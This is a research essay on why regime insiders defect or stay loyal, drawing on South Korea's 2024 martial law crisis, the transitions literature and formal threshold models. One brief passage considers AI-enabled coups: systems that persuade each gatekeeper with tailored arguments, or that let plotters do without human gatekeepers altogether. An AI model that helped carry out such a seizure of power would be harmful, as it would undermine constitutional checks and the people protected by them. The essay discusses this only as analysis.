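# Structural interests and persuadable choice in explanations of elite defection

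## What elite defection is, and what it means to call it structural or persuadable

Elite defection is the withdrawal of cooperation from a ruler, or would-be ruler, by someone he depends on, such as a commander, minister, legislator, judge or senior official. It often determines whether a regime survives. BTI Blog's *Militaries Hold the Key to Power in a Dictator’s Endgame* reports that when military leaders shifted their loyalty during mass protests, the dictator usually left office within a year. When they cracked down on the protesters instead, the dictator still lost office in 12 of 19 cases, mostly through pressure and shifting allegiances inside his own coalition. Some scholars think that position, recruitment and material stakes largely fix in advance whether an insider defects. Others think the decision depends on beliefs, framing and expectations that could have been different.

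Colonel Cho Seong-hyun of South Korea had to make such a decision in a few minutes. At 22:27 on 3 December 2024 the president, Yoon Suk-yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, which has the constitutional power to demand that martial law end. Cho commanded the 1st Security Group of the Capital Defense Command. According to The Asia Business Daily's *'Martial Law Commander' Jo Seong-hyeon*, he later confirmed to the Constitutional Court that between 00:31 and 01:00 his superior, Lee Jin-woo, ordered him to enter the main building and pull the lawmakers out. Lee then told him that other troops were already inside and that he should support them from outside. Asia News Network's *Court adds extra hearing to impeached South Korean President Yoon’s trial* (2025) reports Cho's testimony that he did not pass this order on, and that he told the units still on their way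 not to cross the Seogang Bridge. "I needed time to think," he said. At 01:02 the Assembly voted to have martial law lifted.

Many things could influence a man in that position. His pay and next promotion depend on the people giving the orders. He may be court-martialed if he disobeys, or imprisoned if he obeys and the president fails. He may feel personally loyal to his commander or to the president. He will also be guessing which side will win and what officers in other units are doing at that moment. And he has to decide whether the order is lawful. Cho seems to have found that hard when he faced what he called citizens "we were supposed to protect".

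### Who leaves whom

Who counts as elite here depends more on function than on rank. Colonel Kim Moon-sang controlled the airspace over Seoul on the night of the martial law operation. Won (2025), in *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*, reports that Kim refused three requests to let the operation's helicopters through because nobody would tell him clearly what the flight was for, and that his refusals delayed the operation by 40 minutes. "Gatekeeper" describes such a person better than "elite", but this report uses the two terms interchangeably.

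An account of defection or loyalty also has to say whom an officer abandoned and whom he supported. In Yemen in 2011, General Ali Mohsen left a dictator for the opposition. Egypt's army backed away from Hosni Mubarak in the same year, and in July 2013, as Neu (2018) notes, it seized power from Mohamed Morsi, the elected president. Both Egyptian moves were defections from the man in office, but they had opposite consequences for elected government. Someone can also join a plot and then leave it. In Seoul, the president was himself the plotter. Colonel Kim Hyun-tae, whose special forces broke the Assembly's windows and shut off its power, obeyed his superiors throughout and, by doing so, abandoned the constitutional order.

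Acquiescence means going along with a seizure of power by obeying, abstaining or failing to object. Whether inaction counts as acquiescence depends on what the plan requires. A plan to drag out lawmakers requires soldiers to act, so a unit that stays on the far side of a river is withholding cooperation. But the same plan requires only silence from a ministry's lawyers, so their silence counts as acquiescence. South Korean prosecutors have charged the defence ministry's legal affairs director with dereliction of duty, alleging that he failed to give the minister the necessary legal advice.

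Albrecht and Ohl, in *Exit, Resistance, Loyalty* (2016), separate three responses to an order to suppress unrest. Soldiers can exit by staying in barracks or going into exile, resist by fighting for the challenger or launching a coup, or remain loyal and use force for the regime. Exit is easy to overlook and can be enough. In the ruling that removed Yoon, the Constitutional Court held that the Assembly could vote so promptly only because of public resistance and "the passive execution of duties by the military and police" (translated in Korea Pro's *Full text*, 2025). One person may also respond differently to different orders. Won writes that the national police chief sent officers to the Assembly but did not cooperate with the order to arrest lawmakers. A court later sentenced him to 12 years for aiding the insurrection, according to The Korea Herald's *Yoon Suk Yeol sentenced to life for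 leading insurrection*.

### The two accounts

The structural account starts with arrangements made long before the crisis. The ruler or his predecessors appointed the officers he now depends on, so they are not a random sample. He may have practised stacking, which is filling key posts with people tied to him by ethnicity, sect, family or faction, so that his fall would also be theirs. He may also have practised counterbalancing, which is keeping rival armed bodies so that no single one can remove him. Such measures are called coup-proofing. He also controls material stakes, which are the salary, rank and safety that a person would keep under one outcome and lose under another. On this account, if these arrangements are thorough, an officer's reflections on legality or the nation's future mostly rationalise the choice that already serves his interests. Even his beliefs are not an independent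 cause, since the ruler may have picked him for holding them.

The Arab uprisings of 2011 provide good material for this view. In The Washington Post's *Why some (but not all) Middle East militaries stand by their leaders*, Albrecht draws on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and witnesses from Bahrain, Yemen and Syria. In Bahrain, members of the ruling family would have lost their positions under reform, and commanders in a small country could easily watch and punish their subordinates, so virtually everyone carried out orders. In Yemen, Mohsen's men followed him into opposition because he paid their salaries directly, which gave him leverage over them. A research project at GIGA, a German research institute, makes the stark general claim that military leaders, at the top of the hierarchy, repress protesters, side with them or stage a coup depending on which option maximises their benefits.

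The choice account starts from a gap in that reasoning, which is that an officer can know his interests without knowing which side will serve them. Taylor, in *Politics and the Russian Army*, reports an argument by Gordon Tullock, a rational-choice theorist, that the winners of a coup will punish neutrality, so an officer should work out who is going to win and commit early enough to earn a reward. Even an officer who follows this advice out of pure selfishness cannot work out the winner from his own rank and salary. He has to forecast, in large part, what other officers will do while they are making the same forecast. O'Donnell and Schmitter built their influential account of transitions from authoritarian rule around this sort of uncertainty. In the first hours, insiders may not even know whether they are in a drill, an emergency or a coup, and small differences in what they hear can lead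 similar people to act differently.

Some of the structural evidence allows for this. Mohsen did not resist in the earliest days of the Yemeni uprising, but did so as the demonstrations continued and he reflected on his own marginalisation and the likely succession of the president's son. His grievance helps explain why he was open to joining the opposition, but the timing depended on how he interpreted events. Counterbalancing may also work partly through expectations. Taylor cites Edward Luttwak's observation that, as of the late 1970s, no paramilitary body had defended a government during a coup attempt. If so, any deterrence these bodies provided came from what plotters feared they would do.

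Taylor, a political scientist, sorts explanations of military behaviour more finely. Structural explanations concern relationships, meaning the formal arrangement of units and the distribution of capabilities among them. Rational explanations concern interests, and cultural ones concern ideas, meaning how people understand themselves and their world. The structural account defined above covers both relationships and interests. Taylor justifies combining them in a footnote, where he says that rational choice is arguably structural because it implies that any rational person in a given situation would act the same way, so the situation explains the act. He also warns that one can always explain an outcome after the fact as somebody's rational choice. An appeal to interests has content only if we specify beforehand which interests will produce which act.

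Culture is harder to classify because it consists of ideas but can be difficult to change through argument. In 1990s Russia, the state was very weak and the army's corporate interests were under threat. The usual theories hold that such conditions make a coup more likely, but the army did not intervene. In *Russia's Passive Army*, Taylor concludes that organisational culture explains this best. He writes in PONARS Eurasia's *The Russian Military Outside Politics* that most Russian officers believe that deciding who rules is not their job. If he is right, the army's interests failed to predict the outcome, but a plotter with a good argument would probably have failed too, because the officers' training throughout their careers had taught them not to intervene. Evidence against an explanation based on material interest therefore doesn't by itself show that anyone was open to persuasion.

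### What can change, and by what means

Four things about an insider can change before he acts: his payoffs (what he will gain or lose), his beliefs about facts, his beliefs about other people, and his values or identity. Inducement changes his payoffs, while persuasion can change only his beliefs, values or identity.

The penalties in Seoul turned out to be severe. The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026) reports 15 years for Lee, Cho's superior, and The Korea Times' *Ex-special forces commander sentenced to 12-year prison term for martial law role* (2026) reports 12 for Kim Hyun-tae. Nobody on the bridge knew those figures at the time. Whether a warning about prison counts as persuasion or inducement can depend on the speaker's power over the penalty. Suppose a friend telephones an officer and says that he will go to prison if he obeys.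 If the friend is only describing the criminal code, this is persuasion, because the penalty already existed and only the officer's estimate of it has changed. If the friend is a prosecutor who can bring charges or offer immunity, the same words may be an inducement.

Beliefs about facts include whether there is an emergency and whether the order is legal. The clearest apparent case of persuasion that night concerned legality. Lieutenant Colonel Ryu Ga-young, legal director of the Army's 1st Corps, reported that the declaration of martial law was unconstitutional and that an order to set up a joint police-military situation room was therefore illegal. The corps sent no troops, while others did. Won credits her advice, but his column offers no evidence on whether her commander would have held back without it.

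Beliefs about others are guesses about who else will obey, who will refuse and who will win. Arguments can change them, and so can news, true or false. Values and identity cover what an officer thinks he owes and to whom. One lieutenant colonel ordered to clear the Assembly later testified, in Won's summary, that the duty to obey applies only when the mission is to defend the nation and its people. Such convictions form slowly, but a speaker with only minutes may still affect which of them an officer applies, for example by describing the people at the gate as citizens or as a mob. The categories also overlap. The loyalty of an officer named Oh, who testified about the president's calls to Lee, had rested partly on a belief about Yoon's conduct. Oh had at first believed that Yoon was acting within the law and would take responsibility. He felt betrayed when one of Yoon's lawyers denied all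 the allegations, as Asia News Network's *Former South Korean president Yoon considered 2nd martial law declaration* recounts.

It can be very difficult to tell from outside which of the four moved a person, and Cho's own case is now a criminal trial about this question. He received a medal for his conduct, and a first special counsel declined to charge him, judging that his response to Lee's orders was passive or amounted to refusal. A second special counsel indicted him on 19 August 2026. His defence, as the Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge* reports it, is that he thought the deployment was an unannounced counter-terrorism drill and was deliberately passive at the bridge. According to Herald Business' *Cho Seong-hyeon faces insurrection charges for relaying order to deploy troops*, the prosecutors have evidence that he told the waiting units to leave their firearms in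 the vehicles and take batons. That could have been preparation for removing lawmakers or a precaution against bloodshed. The prosecutors also suspect that he turned the troops back only after the Assembly's vote.

The explanation therefore depends on a difference of a few minutes. If Cho stopped the units before 01:02, he probably acted on doubts about the mission or its legality. If he stopped them later, he may simply have seen who had won. OhmyNews' *'내란 가담 안했다'는 조성현에게 재판장이 건넨 질문* reports that at the first hearing, in November 2026, the presiding judge asked Cho why he thought citizens were blocking the doors, and told the defence to state in writing what he had believed at the time. Cho denies all the charges.

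### Room for persuasion

Room for persuasion is how far the choice or the outcome would change if an officer's beliefs or values were different but his position and payoffs (his post, pay, patron and the penalties he faces) stayed the same. For example, a hypothetical colonel will join a plot if he thinks it has at least a 60% chance of success. If he puts the chance at 55%, modestly encouraging news would persuade him to join. If his stakes were such that he needed 95%, hardly anything a plotter could say would persuade him. Even persuading the colonel who needs 60% would not change the outcome if the plot already has all the units it needs, or if it will fail with or without him. And a change in belief that would have altered his choice matters little in practice if nobody could have brought it about in the time available.

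An outcome is contingent if it could easily have gone the other way, but that does not make it persuadable, because an accident can decide it. Jones and Olken's *Hit or Miss?* (2009) compared successful assassinations of autocrats with failed attempts. A country whose autocrat died was 13 percentage points more likely to move toward democracy in the following year, according to NBER's *Do Assassinations Change History?* (2008). The path of a bullet affected a country's institutions, and persuasion could not have changed that path. Accidents can affect defections too. Cho's lawyer told the court that Cho and Lee had not been able to communicate accurately, and a garbled call can halt a battalion even if no officer objects to the order. So a historian who shows that a crisis could easily have ended differently has refuted the claim that structure determined the result, but has not yet shown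 that persuasion could have changed it. The converse error is to assume that if position explains most of the variation among a thousand officers, it also determines what each of them does. It might still leave undecided the officer whose unit is nearest the parliament.

The amount of room for persuasion affects what AI could do for someone trying to seize power. A system that could address each gatekeeper separately, at the hour of decision, with arguments fitted to his doubts, would help a plotter greatly if beliefs decide whether gatekeepers cooperate, but rather little if their appointments and stakes have already decided it. The same is true for anyone using such a system to urge refusal. A plotter might also use AI to do without the gatekeepers altogether, which is the central danger in a report on AI-enabled coups by Forethought, a research organisation. Each kind of evidence needs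 separate assessment, because each method tends to find the cause it is designed to detect. Researchers comparing many countries can count paramilitary units and measure military budgets, but they cannot measure what a colonel thought as he made his decision. Interviewers ask the colonel for his reasons, so reasons are what they collect. Modellers' results reflect the mixture of interest and belief they assumed at the start. Experimenters can isolate the effect of a message, though mostly on people who have never commanded troops during a coup.

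## The transitions literature's case for uncertain choice, and the structural reply

In the 1970s most scholars of Latin American dictatorship explained it by economics. They thought countries that industrialised late and depended on foreign capital tended to produce military regimes, and few asked how such a regime might end. In *Speculations About the Prospective Demise of Authoritarian Regimes and Its Possible Consequences*, a paper for a 1979 workshop, Schmitter recalls that the question had until recently looked like fantasy. By then dictatorships had fallen in Portugal, Greece and Spain, and *Prospects for Democracy*, an early report from the same project, describes signs of liberalisation in several South American regimes too. The Woodrow Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, commissioned a set of country studies. Two of the organisers, O'Donnell and Schmitter, wrote the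 concluding volume, *Transitions from Authoritarian Rule* (1986), which explains transitions mainly by the decisions of people inside and around the regime.

They had a predecessor in the political scientist Dankwart Rustow. According to Diamond, Fukuyama and colleagues (2014), his 1970 article played a key role in introducing the word "transition" for a change of regime. Rustow thought that democracy came about through conscious decisions, in which a small circle of leaders was likely to play a disproportionate part.

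### Hard-liners and soft-liners

O'Donnell and Schmitter define a transition as the interval between one regime and the next. It starts when the rulers announce that they intend to extend people's rights "and are believed" (p. 10, quoted in Mainwaring 1989, *Transitions to Democracy and Democratic Consolidation*). O'Donnell and Schmitter also claim that every transition begins, directly or indirectly, with important divisions inside the regime (p. 19).

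The main division is between hard-liners and soft-liners. Hard-liners want authoritarian rule to continue, some out of conviction and others to keep their posts. Soft-liners may have been just as ready to use force in the regime's early years. O'Donnell and Schmitter say soft-liners are set apart by their growing awareness that the regime will soon need some form of electoral legitimation (pp. 15–16, quoted in Biekart 2015).

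They therefore define a faction by what its members expect. Two generals with the same rank and pension will fall on opposite sides if one thinks the regime can last another twenty years without elections and the other doesn't. The reason they disagree could itself be structural, since a general who runs a ministry hears about debts and strikes that a general in a remote garrison does not. Abraham Lowenthal, who directed the Center's Latin American programme, admitted in the book's foreword that the contributors had shown more sensitivity to the dilemmas of opposition groups than to the choices of insiders who permit an opening, and that the categories of hard-liner and soft-liner needed refining (p. x).

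In Greece such a split moved the regime first towards harder rule and then towards civilian rule. Middlebrook, in *Notes on Transitions from Authoritarian Rule in Latin America and Latin Europe*, the record of a 1980 project conference, summarises an account by the sociologist Nicos Mouzelis. The coup of 1967 divided the officers from the start. In 1973 the junta's leader, Papadopoulos, attempted a limited liberalisation, and hard-liners under Ioannides took control. Their intervention in Cyprus then ended in a Turkish invasion of the island. The army general staff deserted Ioannides, and Karamanlis, a civilian politician, restored civilian rule. But the generals left Ioannides only after a military disaster had given them more to lose by staying with him. The case confirms that a split mattered, but it offers little evidence about whether anyone could have persuaded the generals to split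 a year earlier.

### Why the usual categories lose their grip

In a settled regime an observer can often predict where people stand from their class, institution or party. O'Donnell and Schmitter call this "normal science methodology", and on page 4 they argue that it is inappropriate during a transition because the categories themselves are in flux. An army commander deciding whether to support elections, for example, can't be sure whether an elected government would prosecute him. That depends on which party wins, which depends in part on an electoral law that nobody has written yet. It also depends on whether the moderate opposition can restrain its radicals, which may be possible only if the commander and his colleagues offer the moderates something first. He wants to stay out of prison throughout, but he can't work out from that alone whether to support elections.

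O'Donnell and Schmitter add that at crucial moments most of the usual actors are likely to be "divided and hesitant about their interests and ideals", and so incapable of acting together. People decide in a hurry, with very inadequate information. O'Donnell and Schmitter call such change "underdetermined" because there are "insufficient structural or behavioral parameters to guide and predict the outcome" (p. 3).

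These passages conflate two kinds of uncertainty. A scholar may be unable to predict what a general will do even though the general has no doubts, or the general himself may be undecided. Only the general's own indecision gives others a chance to persuade him. A surprising outcome is weak evidence that he was undecided, since several firm decisions can combine to produce a surprise.

Uncertainty can also keep people loyal. Schmitter argues in his workshop paper that anyone who thinks of turning against a regime must weigh large risks against doubtful gains, and that most people would rather not make the calculation. He considers this indifference, together with habit, the strongest barrier to a change of regime. If he is right, insiders may carry on as before when a plotter or reformer merely confuses them.

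### Pacts, and the craft of making them

Soft-liners and moderate opponents can reduce the uncertainty by making a pact. O'Donnell and Schmitter describe a pact as an agreement, not always public, in which a select set of actors redefine the rules for exercising power and guarantee one another's vital interests (p. 37). In a typical military version, officers restore basic rights and tolerate some opposition. In return, the moderates promise to avoid violence, not to press too quickly for power, and not to seek punishment for abuses under the dictatorship. O'Donnell and Schmitter thought that pacts made a viable democracy more likely but were not always possible.

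Much of this is inducement, but a promise of immunity influences an officer only to the extent that the officer trusts the next government to keep it, so a negotiator has to persuade as well as offer. Schmitter's workshop paper suggests that the most receptive people would be those who have profited from the regime without depending on it or carrying responsibility for its policies. They have resources and are few enough to act together, and they may abandon the rulers if they feel sure of keeping what they have.

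Negotiators can also bluff. Mainwaring notes that soft-liners try to use the threat of a hard-line coup to strengthen their position. An opposition leader who hears that the colonels will revolt if he demands trials cannot easily check, and if he overestimates the danger he will settle for less. Beliefs clearly affect the bargain here, but they are the beliefs of an opponent of the regime, not one of its gatekeepers.

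Giuseppe Di Palma took the argument for choice furthest in *To Craft Democracies* (1990). He held that capable politicians could build a democracy even in unpromising conditions if they chose rules under which nobody, including the old regime's supporters, would lose everything by losing an election. Insiders who had never wanted democracy might then accept it as a fair bet. This argument too mixes payoffs with beliefs, because the rules determine what a defeated conservative would keep, but he must still be convinced that the winners will follow them.

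### How much they left to structure

O'Donnell and Schmitter say on page 4 that they do not want to be misunderstood as denying that social class or the world economy has causal effects in the long run. They also say on page 3 that they had no theory to test, either when they began or when they finished. Their claim covers the period of transition, so it is compatible with economic conditions having caused the crisis and with economic conditions deciding ten years later whether the new democracy survives. Evidence that rich democracies last longer than poor ones therefore does not contradict their claim.

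Terry Karl, a political scientist who often worked with Schmitter, built this concession into the theory. She argued in 1990 that even at the most fluid moment, people's decisions respond to existing economic structures and political institutions, an idea she called "structured contingency". She had studied Venezuela, where the parties negotiated a pact in 1958. Oil revenue made a deal far easier because it gave them enough to satisfy business, labour and the army at the same time, but the leaders still had to negotiate it.

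Karl also proposed that the way a transition happens affects the democracy that follows. She and Schmitter distinguished four modes (reform, revolution, pact and imposition) according to whether elites or masses dominate and whether there is large-scale violence. In *Reflections on ‘Transitology’*, written more than twenty-five years after the project's early cases, Schmitter explains that hurried bargains can become constitutional rules and leave a democracy with "birth defects". Choices made in a few months would then constrain politicians for decades.

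In the same retrospective, he says he thinks the two main original assumptions, uncertainty and agency, have held up, but their extent varied much more from country to country than he had expected. They were greatest in Portugal, where junior officers overthrew the dictatorship in April 1974 without any prior popular protest, and they tended to diminish in later cases. He suggests they may have diminished because politicians in later transitions could learn from successes such as Spain's, and because pacted and imposed transitions, which leave less room for uncertainty and agency, became more common. In an imposed transition, for instance, a dominant faction of the old rulers keeps enough control to dictate the content and pace of events.

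He had also expected more failures. By his own crude estimate, two out of every three attempts at democratisation in Latin America since 1900 had ended in a return to autocracy. Yet none of the countries he had been examining had suffered an outright or sudden reversion by the time he wrote, even though growth, equality and trust in rulers had often disappointed. The supposed prerequisites of democracy had predicted badly, which favours the choice account. But Schmitter's main explanation for the survival of these democracies concerns interests. Propertied groups discovered that elected governments protected them at least as well as dictators had, and so lost a major incentive to bring the dictators back. (When Schmitter (2010) published an earlier retrospective, O’Donnell (2010), in *Schmitter’s Retrospective*, questioned whether he was underrating the current dangers to democracy.)

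### The structural reply

Scott Mainwaring's 1989 review covers most of the disputed points without fully taking either side. He accepts that a regime must split before it liberalises, but objects that a focus on insiders leaves out the people who push them. Officers may quarrel over something unrelated to democracy, such as whether to open the economy to foreign trade. Opponents outside the regime use the quarrel to mobilise, and some insiders come to favour a political opening only then, to limit their losses. Mainwaring thinks Argentina between 1969 and 1973 suggests that this sequence is more than hypothetical. If so, the soft-liners there were responding to pressure and had fewer options than the word "choice" implies. They still had to judge how much to concede. General Lanusse, who led the regime at the end, judged badly and ultimately agreed to virtually everything he had hoped to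 block.

Mainwaring also objects to generalising across transitions that differed so much. Argentina's later military regime broke down after its defeat in the Falklands war of 1982, whereas Brazil's and Spain's rulers began to liberalise from a position of strength. Linz and Stepan similarly argue, in *The Implications of Prior Regime Type for Transition Paths and Consolidation Tasks*, that the character of the old regime profoundly affects the paths out of it. These arguments concern how many options people had. Even the defeated Argentine officers protected some of their interests, so the defeat did not fully determine the outcome.

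Mainwaring also argues against a purely material explanation of regime change. Adam Przeworski's *Some Problems in the Study of the Transition to Democracy* plots an insider's benefit from joining a move for change against the number of others who join. Przeworski preferred to explain regime change by conflicts of interest within the ruling bloc rather than by lost legitimacy. Mainwaring replies that effective repression requires a cohesive repressive apparatus, and that this cohesion will almost certainly erode if powerful insiders stop accepting the regime's right to rule. He adds that people in similar objective positions can respond in radically different ways because they have different identities. His one large concession is that a regime resting mainly on the army can survive widespread unpopularity as long as the army stays united. The officers' beliefs therefore matter most, but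 his review contains little direct evidence about what they were.

Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman argued in *The Political Economy of Democratic Transitions* (1995) that a dictator keeps business, officials and officers loyal partly by paying them, through contracts, protected markets, salaries and subsidies. When a severe economic crisis takes away the money, business owners withdraw their support, protests spread, and officers disagree about whether to repress the protests or leave office. Haggard and Kaufman objected that writers on strategic choice described the bargaining between soft-liners and opponents without explaining where each side's power came from. In their comparison, rulers who left during a crisis, as in Argentina and Bolivia, could demand little, while those who left in better times, as in Chile and South Korea, obtained more of what they wanted.

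This explains the terms of departure better than the decision to depart. Mexico's ruling party survived the debt crisis of the 1980s, and Chile's generals handed over a growing economy in 1990, so a crisis was neither sufficient nor necessary for rulers to leave. How Brazil is classified depends on the date chosen. Haggard and Kaufman count it as a crisis transition because the military gave up the presidency in 1985, after the debt crisis had struck. Mainwaring calls it a transition from strength because the opening began about a decade earlier. The debt crisis cannot have caused the earlier decision to begin the opening, but it may well have weakened the officers who had hoped to control its pace.

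However, a crisis reduces the need for persuasion. A businessman whose state contracts have stopped doesn't need anyone to give him a reason to leave the ruler. Still, some of the disillusionment may have come from changed beliefs. According to Mainwaring, Kaufman suggests that coup coalitions begin to disintegrate partly because military governments prove far less reliable than their civilian supporters had imagined. On this account, the supporters changed their minds through experience of the government rather than persuasion.

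The most demanding structural argument comes from Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way. In *Competitive Authoritarianism* (2010), they followed 35 regimes that held real but unfair elections, from the early 1990s to 2008. They explained the outcomes chiefly by the density of a country's economic, political and social ties to the West and by the ruler's organisational power, meaning the reach and cohesion of the ruling party and the security forces. Where Western ties were dense, many members of the elite had something to lose from isolation, and rulers who cheated or repressed faced worse consequences at home and abroad. Where ties were thin, a ruler with cohesive organisations usually survived, and one without them was vulnerable to fairly modest challenges. Levitsky and Way thought that money alone held an elite together poorly in a crisis, and that a shared war, ideology or ethnic identity did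 so much better.

After Robert Mugabe lost the first round of Zimbabwe's 2008 presidential election, commanders who had fought beside him in the liberation war organised the violence that kept him in office. In Georgia in 2003, Eduard Shevardnadze's security forces were poorly paid and had little reason to fight for him, and they did not stop the crowd that drove him out. If Levitsky and Way are right, a skilled persuader would have had little success with Zimbabwe's generals, and Shevardnadze's opponents hardly needed to persuade his forces.

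Even this argument leaves some choices open. A cohesive group will probably act together, but we cannot always infer from its cohesion whom it will support. In November 2017 Zimbabwe's army removed Mugabe in favour of Emmerson Mnangagwa, another veteran of the same struggle. The commanders abandoned Mugabe while staying loyal to the network, and an outside observer in 2008 could not have predicted the date of that move from their war records. Also, where a shared ideology keeps veterans together, their cohesion depends on beliefs, although an outsider would find these hard to change in a week. An article in the Journal of Democracy in October 2018 found that most regimes of this hybrid type had proved strikingly unstable, and that their quasi-democratic institutions often contributed to the breakdown. Strong organisations may therefore have given lasting protection to fewer of these rulers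 than the earlier book would suggest.

### Joining the two levels

Carnegie (2009), in *Mapping Ambiguity in Democratization*, observes that scholars' conclusions about democratisation reflect a tension between structural and actor-centred framings. James Mahoney and Richard Snyder had tried to address this tension in *Rethinking Agency and Structure in the Study of Regime Change* (1999) by comparing ways of combining the two. What they called a funnel strategy begins with the broadest conditions, such as the world economy, and works down through class and institutions to the decisions of leaders. Each step explains some of what the previous one left unexplained. A path-dependent strategy begins with choices at a critical moment and traces how they created institutions that later constrained everyone.

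The order in which analysts consider causes affects how important leadership looks. In the funnel, they consider leadership last and credit it only with what other causes leave unexplained, so its role will usually look small, even though it can be indispensable. Venezuela's oil made a pact feasible, but it would have done nothing for democracy in 1958 if the party leaders had refused to negotiate, and there is no sensible way to divide the credit for that result into percentages. The path-dependent strategy can overstate the role of choice, because a historian who starts by calling a moment critical has already assumed that people could have chosen otherwise. The historian needs independent evidence that they could.

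Mainwaring's objections show that insiders acted under pressure, and Haggard and Kaufman's show that some of them bargained from weakness. Only Levitsky and Way identify conditions under which the gatekeepers as a group would have been very unlikely to choose differently, and they do so only for some regimes.

### Regimes that never split

The 1980 conference examined failures as well as successes, so it is partly unfair to suspect that scholars studied only regimes whose elites had divided. The suspicion arises because they took up the subject in response to several dictatorships that were already relaxing their control. Middlebrook lists some thirteen countries that the conference examined. Seven had made relatively successful transitions, Brazil and Mexico were liberalising under authoritarian rule, and Nicaragua had just had a revolution. In Argentina, Bolivia and Chile, the attempt at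 transition had failed or authoritarian rule had persisted.

But events soon weakened the comparison. By the time the book appeared in 1986, Argentina and Bolivia had elected governments. The editors also added Uruguay and Turkey later because, according to the preface, "developments in these countries called for their inclusion". And a failed opening is different from a regime in which no one important ever considered one. The project had few cases of the second kind, in which elites under strain stayed united, though many existed. The index Schmitter cites in his retrospective counts 75 attempts at democratisation and 53 continuing autocracies.

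How much this matters depends on the claim. Looking at transitions is the right way to test whether every transition begins with a split, because a single transition without one would refute the claim. But the claim risks being true by definition. Mainwaring finds it difficult to imagine a change of regime against a uniformly cohesive coalition committed to staying in power, and it is difficult, because some insider nearly always has to give way before power changes hands.

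The missing cases are a bigger problem for claims about what causes a split or what a split causes. Suppose 30 of 60 dictatorships develop serious quarrels at the top, and 10 of those quarrels end in a transition. A scholar who studies only those 10 will find a quarrel every time and may conclude that quarrels bring dictators down, although 20 of the 30 do not. The scholar will also learn nothing about why the 30 dictatorships without quarrels stayed united. Perhaps their officers were just as uncertain and might have been persuaded to defect, but nobody approached them. Or perhaps their rulers had chosen officers so carefully that no approach would have worked.

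Extending the argument to new regions raised similar difficulties. Bunce, in *Should Transitologists Be Grounded?*, questioned the assumption that the end of communism in eastern Europe was a variation on what had happened in the south. An insider in a communist party-state had a different career history, and could expect different property and prospects, than an Argentine colonel who could return to barracks. Calling both soft-liners does not show that they acted for the same reasons.

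### Changed beliefs in the transition cases

The clearest evidence about beliefs in this literature concerns mistakes. When Hugo Banzer, Bolivia's military president, began moving toward elections in November 1977, he had "no sense of being defeated", in the words of Laurence Whitehead, one of the project's editors. He was out of office by the following August. Mainwaring suggests that such errors occur because many authoritarian rulers mistake the silence they have imposed on society for support, or at least acquiescence. Daniel Treisman has since tried to count how often rulers' mistakes of this kind led to democracy. Banzer might have acted differently if he had known how people felt, so there was some room for persuasion. But no one had talked him into his error, and he had made it hard for anyone to tell him the truth.

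Schmitter's remarks about Spain come closer to showing a changed belief behind a decision to leave. He attributes the spread of pacted transitions partly to Spain's early and well-publicised success, which encouraged imitation as far away as Uruguay, Poland and South Africa. He also refers to an accumulated wisdom among conservative supporters of autocracy that democracy did not much threaten their property, privileges or ability to compete. A landowner or general who had expected democracy to ruin him could change his mind after watching Spain, even if his own circumstances stayed the same.

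Yet their circumstances often changed too. Schmitter himself reports that regional organisations grew surprisingly successful at rewarding democratic behaviour and punishing attempts to restore autocracy, most of all in countries that hoped to join the European Union. These inducements arrived in the same years as the lessons from Spain. To separate their effects, a researcher would need to know what an insider believed before and after he heard the news from Spain, and to compare him with someone in a similar post, facing similar rewards, who had not heard it or had not believed it. The original project had little of this material. Some contributors wrote before the transition in their country had begun, and others during it or immediately afterwards, when officers had good reason to conceal why they had moved. In most of these studies, a general in Montevideo who agreed to negotiate because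 Spain's officers had kept their careers would look much the same as one who agreed because a politician had privately promised him immunity.

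## Formal models: how fixed interests and shifting beliefs combine

Case studies rarely separate an insider's rewards from his expectations, but a formal model can do so by assumption. In his working paper for the Wilson Center project, Przeworski held an insider's interests fixed and let only his expectations vary.

In Przeworski's model, a member of the ruling bloc must decide whether to join a move to liberalise, which succeeds if enough insiders take part, say ten. If he joins and fewer than nine others do, he will probably suffer for it. If nine others join, he is on the winning side and can expect a reward. If he holds back, he keeps the benefits of power if the move fails but is among the losers if it succeeds. Przeworski concluded from this that interests may be quite stable during a crisis and still predict behaviour badly when expectations of success shift rapidly.

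He therefore suggested that several of the usual causes of a regime's collapse are really signals. Some are objective signals that give everyone involved good grounds to expect a conflict at the top, such as the approaching death of a founder with no settled successor, an economic crisis, mass unrest or strong foreign pressure. Others are only rumours that somebody is about to move. On Przeworski's reading, an economic crisis could break up a ruling coalition before it stopped any of the payments that Haggard and Kaufman emphasised, because each minister expects the others to react. Discontent counts as a signal only when it is visible, since a thousand officials could privately lose faith in the ruler without any of them learning that the others had. A rumour needs no change in conditions, though Przeworski says little about when insiders would believe one.

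### The joining threshold

Przeworski acknowledged that this set-up yields no predictions until someone puts values on the outcomes. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo 2026), which estimates its model from data on coups, uses about the simplest values possible. Joining a successful move brings a benefit b, joining a failed one brings a loss k, and staying out brings nothing either way. If p is the chance of success, joining is worth pb − (1 − p)k. That is positive when p is greater than k/(b + k), which is the person's joining threshold, the chance of success above which he would join.

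Suppose a colonel and a general would each gain 1 from success, but the colonel would lose 3 from failure and the general would lose 9. The ruler's cousin would gain nothing from success, because any new government would dismiss him. The table shows what joining is worth to each of them as news raises the chance of success from 60% to 80%.

| | b | k | Joining threshold | Value of joining at 60% | Value of joining at 80% |
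|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel | 1 | 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| General | 1 | 9 | 0.90 | −3.0 | −1.0 |
| Cousin | 0 | 3 | none | −1.2 | −0.6 |

The news changes the colonel's decision but not the general's. No forecast will change the cousin's, since he would gain nothing even from certain success. In Baker and colleagues' model, no attempt takes place when b is zero or negative, so nobody has to guess what others will do. Stacking protects a ruler in this way, because if his appointees have nothing to gain from his fall, it matters little how likely they think it is.

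The chance of success an officer needs depends only on the ratio of k to b. An officer who needs a 60% chance stands to lose 1.5 times what he could gain, and one who needs a 95% chance stands to lose 19 times what he could gain. Persuasion can change p, while inducement changes b or k.

The formula can mislead if insiders who stay out also lose something when the move succeeds. Przeworski's insider suffers when he misses a successful move, and Tullock thought that the winners of a coup would punish neutrality. If a holdout loses c when the move succeeds, the joining threshold falls to k/(b + c + k). With c at 5, the general's threshold drops from 0.9 to 0.6, and the same news would now persuade him to join. The cousin might join as well if the winners would dismiss a helper but imprison a bystander. Family ties therefore keep him from joining only if he also believes that he would fare no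 better by helping the new rulers than by holding out against them.

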